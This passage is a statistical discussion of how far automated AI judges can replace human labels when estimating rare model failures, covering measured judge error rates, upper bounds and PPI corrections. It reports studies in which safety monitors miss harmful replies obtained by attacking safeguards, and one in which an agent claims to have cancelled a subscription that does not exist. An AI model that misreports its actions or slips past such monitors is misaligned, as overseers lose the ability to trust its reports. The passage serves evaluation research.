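A graded score can rank cases well and still save almost nothing. In their study of sample-size planning, Chen and colleagues used 33,126 photographs of skin lesions, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. They calculated how many confirmed diagnoses a study would need to detect a change of one percentage point in that rate. Three models scored another 10,000 photographs. The second column gives the chance that a model scores a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion:

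| Model's inputs | Melanoma ranked higher | Diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 1,334 |
| Patient and lesion details only | 72% | 1,299 |
| Simple image features | 79% | 1,310 |
| Features from CLIP, a pretrained image model | 83% | 1,296 |

The best model saved 3% of the diagnoses, and ρ² was below 0.05 for all three models. The ranking measure compares one melanoma with one harmless lesion, but the photographs contain about 55 harmless lesions for every melanoma. If even a small fraction of the harmless lesions score high, those lesions can outnumber the melanomas.

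Iyanda and Arief's simulated power line shows that rarity alone does not force the saving to zero. They lowered the outage rate from one day in a thousand to one in a million and measured ρ² for several predictors:

| Predictor | ρ² at 1 in 1,000 | ρ² at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast above a threshold | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Temperature above a threshold | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees, a standard machine-learning model | 0.64 | 0.60 |
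| Best possible score from the same information | 0.65 | 0.63 |

In this simulation, extreme heat causes many of the rarest overloads, so temperature remains a useful warning however rare overloads become. The demand forecast agrees with the load on ordinary days but not on extreme ones.

The boosted trees did this well only because Iyanda and Arief trained them on 10,000 simulated days chosen to include many hot days with high demand. When they trained the same model on 10,000 ordinary days, ρ² was 0.34 at a failure rate of one in a thousand, 0.05 at one in ten thousand and zero at lower rates. The simulator could produce as many extreme days as they wanted. Someone training a judge to recognize rare failures may have few examples, and artificial failures made for training may not resemble real ones.

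The best-possible row reflects a general limit that they prove. Let η be the true chance of failure given everything the judge can see about an output. For any score based on that information,

ρ² ≤ Var(η)/[θ(1 − θ)].

A score reaches this limit only if it rises linearly with η. A better threshold or a finer scale can bring a judge closer to the limit but can't raise the limit itself.

Neither remedy therefore helps with failures that the judge scores like acceptable outputs. Suppose 80% of failures receive the same spread of scores as acceptable outputs, perhaps because the model gives a confident wrong answer that the judge accepts as correct. Even if the score identified the other 20% perfectly, the factor could not exceed 1.25, the same as for Judge B. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the hidden failures reduces the saving. At θ = 1%, flagging an effectively random tenth of the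 outputs that Judge B passes would catch 8 more failures per 10,000 outputs but add 990 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise from 20% to 28%, while the share of human labels saved would fall from 20% to 0.4%.

Raising the limit requires giving the judge information that separates the hidden failures from acceptable outputs, such as a reference answer or a record of an agent's actions. In Iyanda and Arief's simulation, halving the part of the load that was hidden from every predictor raised the maximum ρ² from 0.64 to 0.79, and doubling that part lowered the maximum to 0.38.

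## How often judges miss failures

The number of human labels a judge saves depends on its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, and both vary widely between judges. In studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared automated judges with human reviewers, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. Most of these judges would save about half of the human labels on the pools in those studies. If the failure rate were 1% and the judges' error rates stayed the same, nearly all of them would save less than a tenth.

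### Measured error rates

Four studies report enough detail to fill in a full count table.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants that remember earlier tasks and may, for example, pass one patient's details to another. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with access to the memory and one without. The researchers also combined the judge's two verdicts with a search for matching text in the memory to decide whether the memory had caused a failure.

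*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. Two experts labelled the answers, counting an answer as a failure if it justified violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four language models then judged the same answers. The counts below come from the prompt with detailed instructions and no examples.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, sent chatbots harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in different tenses, and had two experts label 270 of the replies. They report that the automated judge had a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but they divided both error counts by all 270 replies. The judge missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

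The last row is the 200-response check from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, which an earlier section used as an example.

| Task | Judge | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, no memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 | 4 | 35 | 737 |
| Office assistant, with memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 | 2 | 112 | 566 |
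| Did memory cause the failure? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 0 | 80 | 694 |
| Human rights | GPT-4o-mini | 986 | 112 | 252 | 2,006 |
| Human rights | Grok 4.1 Fast | 869 | 229 | 153 | 2,105 |
| Human rights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 900 | 198 | 195 | 2,063 |
| Human rights | Fanar 27B | 110 | 318 | 16 | 1,793 |
| Harmful requests, English and Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 167 | 26 | 10 | 67 |
| Harmful requests, AIRBench | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 23 | 17 | 87 |

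The next table converts these counts into rates, in the same order. The label-saving factor assumes unlimited judge labels and the best weight.

| Task and judge | Failure rate in the pool | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision | ρ² | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, Claude | 10% | 95% | 5% | 69% | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| With memory, Claude | 21% | 99% | 17% | 61% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Caused by memory, Claude | 9% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
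| Human rights, GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 90% | 11% | 80% | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| Human rights, Grok | 33% | 79% | 7% | 85% | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Human rights, Gemini | 33% | 82% | 9% | 82% | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Human rights, Fanar | 19% | 26% | 1% | 87% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| English and Hausa, Gemini | 71% | 87% | 13% | 94% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| AIRBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 76% | 16% | 81% | 0.36 | 1.6 |

As the judge in the office-assistant study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed almost no failures, and nearly all of its errors were false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted 159 disagreements between the judge and the annotator. In 78, the judge had flagged routine professional work, in 31 it had cited information that was not in the reply, and in 26 it had treated a person's own data as someone else's.

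The same judge was also much more useful on some data than on others. On replies to real emails from the energy company Enron, the reported rates imply that it caught 18 failures, missed none and raised 2 false alarms, a factor of about 9. On simulated emails to a university registrar, they imply that it caught 51, missed 2 and raised 58 false alarms, a factor of 1.4. Eighteen failures are too few to estimate the higher factor precisely, but the gap is large enough that using a factor from another dataset is risky.

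On human rights, Grok and Fanar made more errors by missing failures than by flagging acceptable answers, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Gemini's two kinds of error were almost equal in number here, although Raad and colleagues group it with the judges that mostly miss failures. With a shorter prompt, Gemini wrongly flagged 224 acceptable answers and missed 189 failures.

Fanar's figures also exclude the answers its safety filter blocked. The filter blocked 61% of the failures but only 20% of the acceptable answers, so blocked answers were more likely to be failures than the others. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Fanar's sensitivity on the remaining answers from 26% to 45%.

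Changing the model behind a judge can reverse the direction of its errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human verdicts on 931 attempts by AI agents at phone tasks. Among the attempts that nearly all judging methods got wrong, one underlying model mostly rejected successful attempts, while another mostly accepted failed ones. The best judge was right on 90.9% of attempts. Successes and failures were nearly balanced, so this accuracy implies a factor of about 3 if the judge's two error rates are equal.

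### A gate that reported nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a working agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge scores each test conversation, and an automated gate passes or fails it. Reviewers who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, although the gate had reported no failures.

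The researchers did not measure how often the gate flags good conversations, so there is no full table of counts. In the second batch, however, the gate flagged nothing. Because every output got the same label, the gate's labels provide no information about the failure rate and do not reduce the number of human labels needed.

The judge had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these became a reported failure. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes and fixed checks, so the judge's scores could not affect it. The scoring form also had only three categories: customer intent, brand voice and personalization. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, 113 were filed under brand voice.

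An evaluator could treat the notes as flags instead, but many would probably be false alarms. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output; one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. If that sample is typical, either annotator would find defects in fewer than a fifth of conversations. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, so at most about a third of its notes could be correct.

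### Safety judges under attack

Judges do much worse on replies that people have obtained by attacking a model's safeguards. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers used five methods to draw harmful replies from four open-weight models. They screened the replies with a judge called StrongREJECT and had people label 6,642 of those it flagged. Only 1,437 were harmful, a precision of 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

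The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. The judges did little better than chance, with reported accuracies including 51%, 54% and 59%. On a balanced set, s − f = 2 × accuracy − 1, so a judge with 59% accuracy has s − f = 0.18. Since ρ² can't exceed s − f, the label-saving factor for that judge is at most 1.22.

The judges also tended to fail on the same replies. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. The researchers released a dataset called JudgeStressTest, which contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges agreed with people.

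People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so these figures are not error rates for attacked models in general. The harmless replies in this sample were unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. The many plain refusals that StrongREJECT did not flag would be much easier to judge. The labels also don't cover harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

### Which failures judges miss

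Some failures show up only when a reader compares several turns of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A reviewer has to look back several turns to notice that the agent has lost the order or changed the price. The researchers rate the judge's chance of catching such failures as close to none, compared with "medium" for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

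These ratings are rough, and the judge's notes make them harder to interpret. Most of the notes concerned confirmations and carts, which usually depend on earlier turns. The judge therefore seems to have detected many problems that depend on earlier turns but did not reach the gate. The test conversations also contained more of these problems than conversations with ordinary customers would.

Other failures don't show up in what the judge reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-service agent and planted 300 faults in correct runs, so the true labels were known without human review. Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may issue a refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible.

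A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often, because the text it read was the same, so these flags are not evidence that it detected the faults. Over all six fault types, its sensitivity was 61% and its false-alarm rate was 33%, which gives a factor of only 1.06. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had a sensitivity of 99% but would save no human labels.

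When Mohammadi showed the larger model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of the faults that leave the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 fault-free runs. But it then missed most invented promises in the reply itself. It caught one wording in all 8 attempts, but the other three in only 1 of 42. In one run, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record, and the judge passed the run with 92% confidence.

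Taking a majority vote over three attempts by the same judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases all three attempts missed the fault.

Judges may also overlook harm that comes with a reasonable-sounding argument. Said and Sani describe their judge's 26 misses as subtle forms of harm. Raad and colleagues found that chatbots rarely rejected human rights openly, and instead argued from efficiency, security or scientific neutrality. For instance, three of the four chatbots supported heavier policing of some neighbourhoods on the basis of crime statistics. Raad and colleagues argue that ordinary safety filters would not catch such answers, but they do not show whether their own judges' misses were of this kind.

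The evidence that judges are lenient towards related models is weaker. In a check by Said and Sani, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. The two judges gave identical rates for Claude 4.5 Opus. Judging by the percentages, the check probably used about 50 replies per model, so the whole difference may come from four replies.

### Why test pools flatter judges

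In the count tables, failures made up between 9% and 71% of each pool. When failures are that common, even a judge with many false alarms can have high precision.

Results on ordinary traffic can look very different. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares classifiers that look for harmful content in Polish users' prompts, rather than in models' replies. The researchers ran them on 3,000 random prompts from real users, and people checked the results against each classifier's own definition of harm. The reported rates imply these counts:

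| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 8% |

Three of the classifiers found almost the same number of harmful prompts, but one raised 27 times as many false alarms as another. Because ρ² can't exceed precision, Qwen3Guard could save at most 11% of the human labels on this traffic, even if it caught every harmful prompt. *Baszta* (2026) points out that such broad classifiers still score well on test sets with a lot of harmful text. One of the paper's test sets is 44% harmful, and another is entirely harmful, so every flag on it is correct.

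The next table applies the same adjustment to the judges from the count tables. It keeps each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate and lowers the failure rate to 1%:

| Task and judge | Precision in the test pool | Precision at 1% | Factor in the test pool | Factor at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, Claude | 69% | 17.5% | 2.7 | 1.19 |
| With memory, Claude | 61% | 5.7% | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Human rights, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 7.5% | 2.4 | 1.06 |
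| Human rights, Fanar | 87% | 22.7% | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| English and Hausa, Gemini | 94% | 6.3% | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| AIRBench, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 4.5% | 1.6 | 1.03 |

At a failure rate of 1% on the human-rights task, Fanar would save as many human labels as GPT-4o-mini. Fanar catches only 26% of failures, compared with 90% for GPT-4o-mini, but its low false-alarm rate compensates for the failures it misses.

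This adjustment assumes that the error rates stay the same on ordinary traffic. Whether they do depends on how researchers built the test pool. If they added failures typical of real ones, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate still apply, but precision does not. If they picked outputs according to the judge's verdict, precision and the failure rate among passed outputs still apply, but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do not.

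The 200-response check shows how large this distortion can be. The judge flagged 45% of the responses in the check, but only 7.5% of all responses from one of the two models and 0.63% from the other. The 16% false-alarm rate measured in the check therefore can't apply to all responses from either model, because the judge would then have flagged at least 16% of them.

The sensitivity of 76% may be just as misleading. The human reviewer checked some of the responses that the judge had passed and found failures in 21% of them. If those were typical of all passed responses, the true failure rate across the two models would be about 23%, and the judge would catch only 14% of failures. But the checked responses may have been unusually difficult, in which case the real sensitivity is higher than 14%.

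Leaving out borderline cases also makes a judge look better. Raad and colleagues excluded answers that the experts called partially aligned with human rights, then separately tested the judges on 711 of them. GPT-4o-mini flagged 62% of these. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to 79% if these answers count as failures, and its false-alarm rate rises from 11% to 23% if they count as acceptable.

Finally, a test pool contains only failures that somebody planted or recognized, which may be easier to spot than the rest. Mohammadi let a language model run the customer-service agent and used fixed rules to find its mistakes. In 13 of 60 runs, the agent stopped too early or reached the wrong outcome. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted faults of the same type. In the 7 failed runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply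 that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted faults followed this pattern.

Human reviewers also miss failures. In the coffee-ordering study, one annotator found defects in 15 conversations, and the other found defects in only 8 of those. A failure that both the reviewer and the judge miss counts as a correct pass, so the measured sensitivity is too high whenever they tend to miss the same failures.

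A judge's false-alarm rate is also uncertain when it is measured on few acceptable outputs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the label-saving factor would be 6.7 with no false alarms and 1.8 with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

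## Upper bounds when reviewers find no failures

When a model rarely fails, reviewers who read a few hundred outputs often find no failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 300 random outputs contain no failures about 74% of the time. The estimate is then 0%, but the evaluator still needs to know how high the true rate could be. A simple formula gives this upper bound from the human labels alone, and adding an automated judge's labels can lower it very little.

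### The 3/n rule

If the true failure rate is θ, the chance that n random outputs contain no failures is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Human labels, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
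| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that a trial without adverse events does not show that the risk is zero.

Certifying that a model fails on less than 0.1% of outputs therefore takes 2,995 labels with no failures. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of producing no failures in 2,995 outputs. If reviewers find one failure, the evaluator needs about 4,740 labels in total to certify the same tolerance.

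The multiplier depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting matching records in large collections, sets its upper bound at the rate where a sample would still have a 10% chance of containing no matches. This gives a 90% bound of about 2.3/n. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n. The step-checking judge in the previous section raised no false alarms in 100 runs, so its 95% interval extended to 3.6%.

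The formula also assumes that the n labels are independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives when an AI evaluation method was checked on 20 components. The exact upper limit on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand. Counting each combination of component and test condition separately gave 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this figure as descriptive only. Results from the same component may succeed or fail together, so they can carry less information than the same number of independent results. The same caution applies when an evaluator samples ten outputs from each of 30 prompts and counts them as 300 labels.

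A test that finds no failures can also be too weak to distinguish a model from a safer one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a run of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and calculates how much a run with no failures should change the odds that a model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result lowers the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers them by only about a quarter.

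Kaur also points out that at the 1% rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In that case both results favour the lower rate, because a model that failed 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, and even one failure is fewer than that.

### How the usual interval collapses

Suppose that reviewers find no failures in 300 outputs and the judge flags none of them. In a separate judged set, the judge flags 20 of 20,000 outputs, or 0.1%. The judge's measured error is zero, so the PPI estimate is 0.1%. The variance of that error is also zero in the labelled set, which removes the second term under the square root:

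0.1% ± 1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / 20,000 + 0/300) = 0.1% ± 0.044 points.

The interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.14%. Its upper end is a seventh of the bound from the human labels, although the evaluator has no evidence about how many failures the judge misses. A larger judged set would narrow the interval further.

These data could easily come from a model with a failure rate of 0.5% and a judge like Judge B, which catches one failure in five and raises no false alarms. That judge would flag 0.1% of outputs, as observed. The 300 labelled outputs would contain no failures about 22% of the time, and in those cases the top of the interval would be less than a third of the true rate.

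The PPI interval can collapse even when reviewers find failures, because the judge's measured error is still zero if it flagged all of them. In this example, the labelled set contains no failures that the judge missed 30% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time. The textbook interval from the human labels alone contains the true rate about 78% of the time, because it collapses only when the labelled set contains no failures.

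PPI++ still gives an interval from 0% to 0% when reviewers find no failures in the labelled set. The estimated covariance between human and judge labels is then zero, so the estimated weight on the judge's labels is zero too. If the judge also gives every item in that set the same label, software that estimates the variance of the judge's labels from that set alone divides zero by zero.

Coverage is also too low when failures are rare but not absent. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. Their smallest labelling budget was 2.5% of the transactions, which would contain 5.6 frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, both for PPI and for random sampling without predictions.

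Three methods that used the model's predictions to choose which transactions to label did much worse, with coverage of 63% to 82%. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was 39 frauds to which the model had given a fraud probability below 1%. The methods seldom selected these frauds, and a sample without them gave an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow.

Arawjo found similar problems with small samples in simulations of yes/no data. The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 83% of the time on average and 17% of the time in the worst case. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contained it at least 95% of the time in every case.

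### Caught and missed failures

A valid bound has to allow for failures that the judge misses. The failure rate is the sum of two parts:

θ = share of outputs that are caught failures + share of outputs that are missed failures.

The first part can't exceed the flag rate, p, which the judged set measures precisely. Only human labels can bound the second part, as an earlier section explained. The evaluator calculates an upper bound for each part and adds the two. If their chances of being too low add up to 5%, the total is a valid 95% upper bound.

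In the example, the evaluator might allow a 1% chance of error for the flag rate and 4% for the missed-failure rate. With 20 flags in 20,000 outputs, the exact bound on the flag rate is 0.17%. With no missed failures in 300 labels, the bound on the missed-failure rate is 1.07%. The total is about 1.2%, which is worse than the 0.99% bound from the human labels alone.

The judge makes the bound worse because the clean labelled set already limits all failures, caught or missed, to 0.99%. The split applies nearly the same limit to the missed failures only and then adds the flags. An evaluator who expects a clean labelled set should therefore plan to use the human-only bound. Calculating both and reporting the lower one could raise the chance of error above 5%.

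The split can help when the labelled set contains failures and the judge has flagged them all. Suppose reviewers find 3 failures in 300 outputs, the judge has flagged all three, and it flags 200 of the 20,000 judged outputs. The split gives an upper bound of about 2.2%, compared with 2.6% from the human labels alone. This works only if the judge rarely flags acceptable outputs. Judge A flags 5% of them, so its flag rate alone would put the bound above 5%. The evaluator would then need people to check a sample of the flagged outputs, which the section on choosing outputs covers.

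A judge is more useful for showing that a model fails. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the exact interval from a sample with no harmful outputs has a lower bound of zero. If people confirm that all 20 flagged outputs in the example are failures, the 95% lower bound on the failure rate is about 0.07%. The judge has found failures that a random sample of 300 outputs would probably have missed, but the upper bound is still about 1%.

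### Why no method can do much better

A more sophisticated statistical method can't remove this limit unless it makes assumptions about the judge. To see why, compare two possible worlds:

| Per 100,000 outputs | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the judge flags | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the judge misses | 0 | 764 |
| Acceptable outputs the judge flags | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable outputs the judge passes | 99,900 | 99,136 |
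| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.86% |

The two worlds differ only in the failures that the judge misses. The judge flags 0.1% of outputs in both, so the evaluator can't tell them apart from judge labels alone, however many there are. To do so, the evaluator needs a human label on at least one of the missed failures. In World 2, a random set of 300 human-labelled outputs includes none of them about 10% of the time, and the evaluator's data then look just like data from World 1.

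Suppose a method gives an upper bound below 0.86% more than half the time in World 1. In World 2, the data look like World 1 data in 10% of cases, and the method would give a bound below the true rate in more than half of those. Its bound would then be too low more than 5% of the time in World 2, so it would not be a valid 95% bound. Any valid method must therefore give a bound of at least 0.86% about half the time or more in World 1, even though the true rate there is 0.1% and the judge is perfect.

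The same argument works for any number of labels n. In World 1, the chance that a valid 95% bound falls below p + x/n is at most about 0.05 × eˣ, where e ≈ 2.718. Setting x to 2.3 makes this limit about one half. So even if the model never fails and the judge never flags anything, a valid bound falls below 2.3/n at most about half the time, and below 1/n at most 14% of the time. With 300 labels, these thresholds are 0.77% and 0.33%.

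The 3/n rule gives a slightly higher bound than 2.3/n, but the difference has no practical use. An evaluator could toss a coin after every clean sample and report an upper bound of 2.3/n for heads and 100% for tails. This method is valid because a model that fails at a rate of 2.3/n produces a clean sample 10% of the time and would get the 2.3/n bound in only half of those cases, or 5% overall. But half of all clean samples would get a bound of 100%, which is useless.

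Bayesian methods can give lower upper bounds because they start from an assumption about the failure rates. In the running example, the method of Hofer and colleagues, described earlier, would put 95% of the probability below about 0.7%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would show no failures in 300 labels about 10% of the time, so for such a model this bound would be too low more than 5% of the time.

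The evaluator can also lower the bound by assuming that the judge catches at least a certain share of failures, as the next section explains. Another option is to change what the test measures. In an invented example from Kaur, an attack makes an unsafe model produce harm 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack would then be as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would be that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, the evaluator would first need to know the attack's success rate on both kinds of model, and the result would not bound the failure rate on ordinary inputs.

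### Bounds that hold at any sample size

Some versions of PPI avoid the bell-curve approximation. They give valid bounds when failures are rare, but these bounds are often higher than the one from human labels alone.

**Non-asymptotic PPI.** The original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes an algorithm that is valid for any number of labels. It uses the judged set to calculate an interval for the flag rate, and the labelled set to calculate an interval for the judge's mean error. The upper bound on θ is the upper end of the first interval minus the lower end of the second. As with caught and missed failures, the evaluator divides the 5% chance of error between the two intervals.

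Each interval comes from an imaginary betting game. To test whether a candidate value m could be the true mean, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each data point in turn. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out m if the gambler reaches $20, and the interval contains every value not ruled out. The method requires only that the data lie within a known range, which is −1 to 1 for the judge's error.

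The gambler makes money slowly when there are no errors. If the evaluator is testing whether missed failures could make up 1% of outputs, a gambler who staked as much as a fair game allows would gain about 1% on each error-free label. The algorithm never stakes more than half of the gambler's money on one label, which cuts the gain to about 0.5% and roughly doubles the bound on missed failures. It also allows for error at both ends of the interval, which raises the bound by about another fifth.

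With the 1% and 4% split used above, 300 error-free labels are consistent with missed failures in up to 2.6% of outputs. The flag rate adds 0.19%, bringing the upper bound to about 2.8%. The exact two-sided interval from the human labels alone has an upper bound of 1.2%.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extends the betting idea. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and the gambler's final wealth is an example. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

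To test a candidate failure rate m, start with an e-value of 1 and multiply it by

e(Y) = 1 + λ(m − Y)

for each output. Here λ is the size of the bet, not the PPI++ weight. The e-value grows a little with each acceptable output and shrinks with each failure. Csillag and colleagues replace the human label with the judge's label on most outputs. They select each output for human labelling with probability π, and for the selected outputs they use

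e(J) + [e(Y) − e(J)]/π.

Dividing by π makes up for the outputs that nobody checks, so the average is the same as if people had labelled everything.

But this division also magnifies each of the judge's mistakes. If people label 300 of 20,300 outputs, π is about 1.5%, and one missed failure counts about 68 times. Unless the bets are very small, the result could become negative, which an e-value can't be. For an upper bound, λ can be at most about π.

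Small bets on many outputs then add up to nearly the same evidence as large bets on a few. When the judge makes no errors on the labelled outputs, the logarithm of the e-value is approximately

20,300 × π × (m − p) = 300(m − p).

It reaches ln 20, or about 3, when m = p + 3/300. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n plus the flag rate, or 1.1% in the example.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator bets only on the failure rate being lower than m. Csillag and colleagues also allow bets in the other direction in their main example of estimating a proportion, and they choose one cap to cover both. When m is small, that cap makes the bets much smaller still. The bound becomes roughly √(3/n), or about 10% with 300 clean labels.

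The table compares the bounds for the running example, with 300 clean labels and 20 flags in about 20,000 judged outputs:

| Method | Upper bound | Valid at this sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0% or undefined | No |
| Plain PPI | 0.14% | No |
| Human labels alone, exact | 0.99% | Yes |
| E-value, betting in one direction | 1.1% | Yes |
| Caught-and-missed split | 1.2% | Yes |
| Non-asymptotic PPI (two-sided) | 2.8% | Yes |
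| E-value, one cap for both directions | About 10% | Yes |

E-values let the evaluator check the result after every label and stop at any time, which the exact binomial bound does not allow. Suppose an evaluator plans to certify a model at a 1% tolerance after 299 clean labels, but continues to 473 if exactly one of the first 299 is a failure. Zero failures in 299 and one in 473 each meet the 95% standard when planned in advance. But with both chances to pass, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would be certified 7.6% of the time. With e-values, the chance of wrongly ruling out the true rate stays at or below 5% whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator can also retrain the judge on the human labels collected so far, as long as the retrained judge is used only on later outputs.

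Csillag and colleagues tested these advantages on problems where the event was not especially rare. They estimated the prevalence of diabetes from survey answers, with true labels for about 1% of people, and got narrower intervals than either the labelled sample alone or plain PPI gave. They think plain PPI's intervals were wider probably because it had to set aside some labels to train its predictor. They also monitored a classifier of forest types while gradually corrupting its labels. With labels for about 0.5% of the data, their method detected the rising error rate much sooner than a test that used only those labels. Treating the predictions as true labels raised the alarm before the error rate had crossed the limit.

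## Corrections based on the judge's error rates

PPI corrects the judge's average error without estimating how often the judge misses failures or raises false alarms. An older group of methods estimates those two rates first, then uses them to calculate the failure rate from the share of outputs the judge flags. The classic version is less precise than PPI when the labelled set is random, but it can still work when the labelled outputs come from a pool whose failure rate differs from the one being estimated.

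### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The flag rate is p = sθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. An evaluator estimates p from the judged set, and s and f from the labelled set.

In the labelled set of 200 from the section on prediction-powered inference, Judge A caught 38 of the 48 failures (79.2%) and flagged 8 of the 152 acceptable outputs (5.3%). It flagged 20% of the judged set. The corrected failure rate is therefore estimated as (20 − 5.3)/(79.2 − 5.3), or 19.9%, compared with 21% from plain PPI and 24% from the human labels alone.

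If the labelled set contains n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + θ² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)².

The three terms in the numerator come from the uncertainty in p, s and f. In the example, they give a 95% interval of 14.9% to 25.0%.

The denominator makes the estimate unstable when s is close to f. Dividing by (s − f)² multiplies the numerator by 1.8 for Judge A, but by 25 for a judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.4. If the estimates of s and f are equal, the formula divides by zero.

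When failures are rare, the corrected estimate is imprecise even if the gap between s and f is large. At a failure rate of 1%, with 300 human labels and unlimited labels from Judge A, its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for human labels alone. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating f. In almost a quarter of samples, the estimated false-alarm rate is higher than the flag rate, which makes the estimated failure rate negative.

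### One formula for both families

The labelled set's own flag rate is p₁ = ŝh + f̂(1 − h), where ŝ and f̂ are the estimated rates and h is the share of failures in the set. Substituting this into the Rogan–Gladen estimate gives

θ̂ = h + (p₂ − p₁)/(ŝ − f̂).

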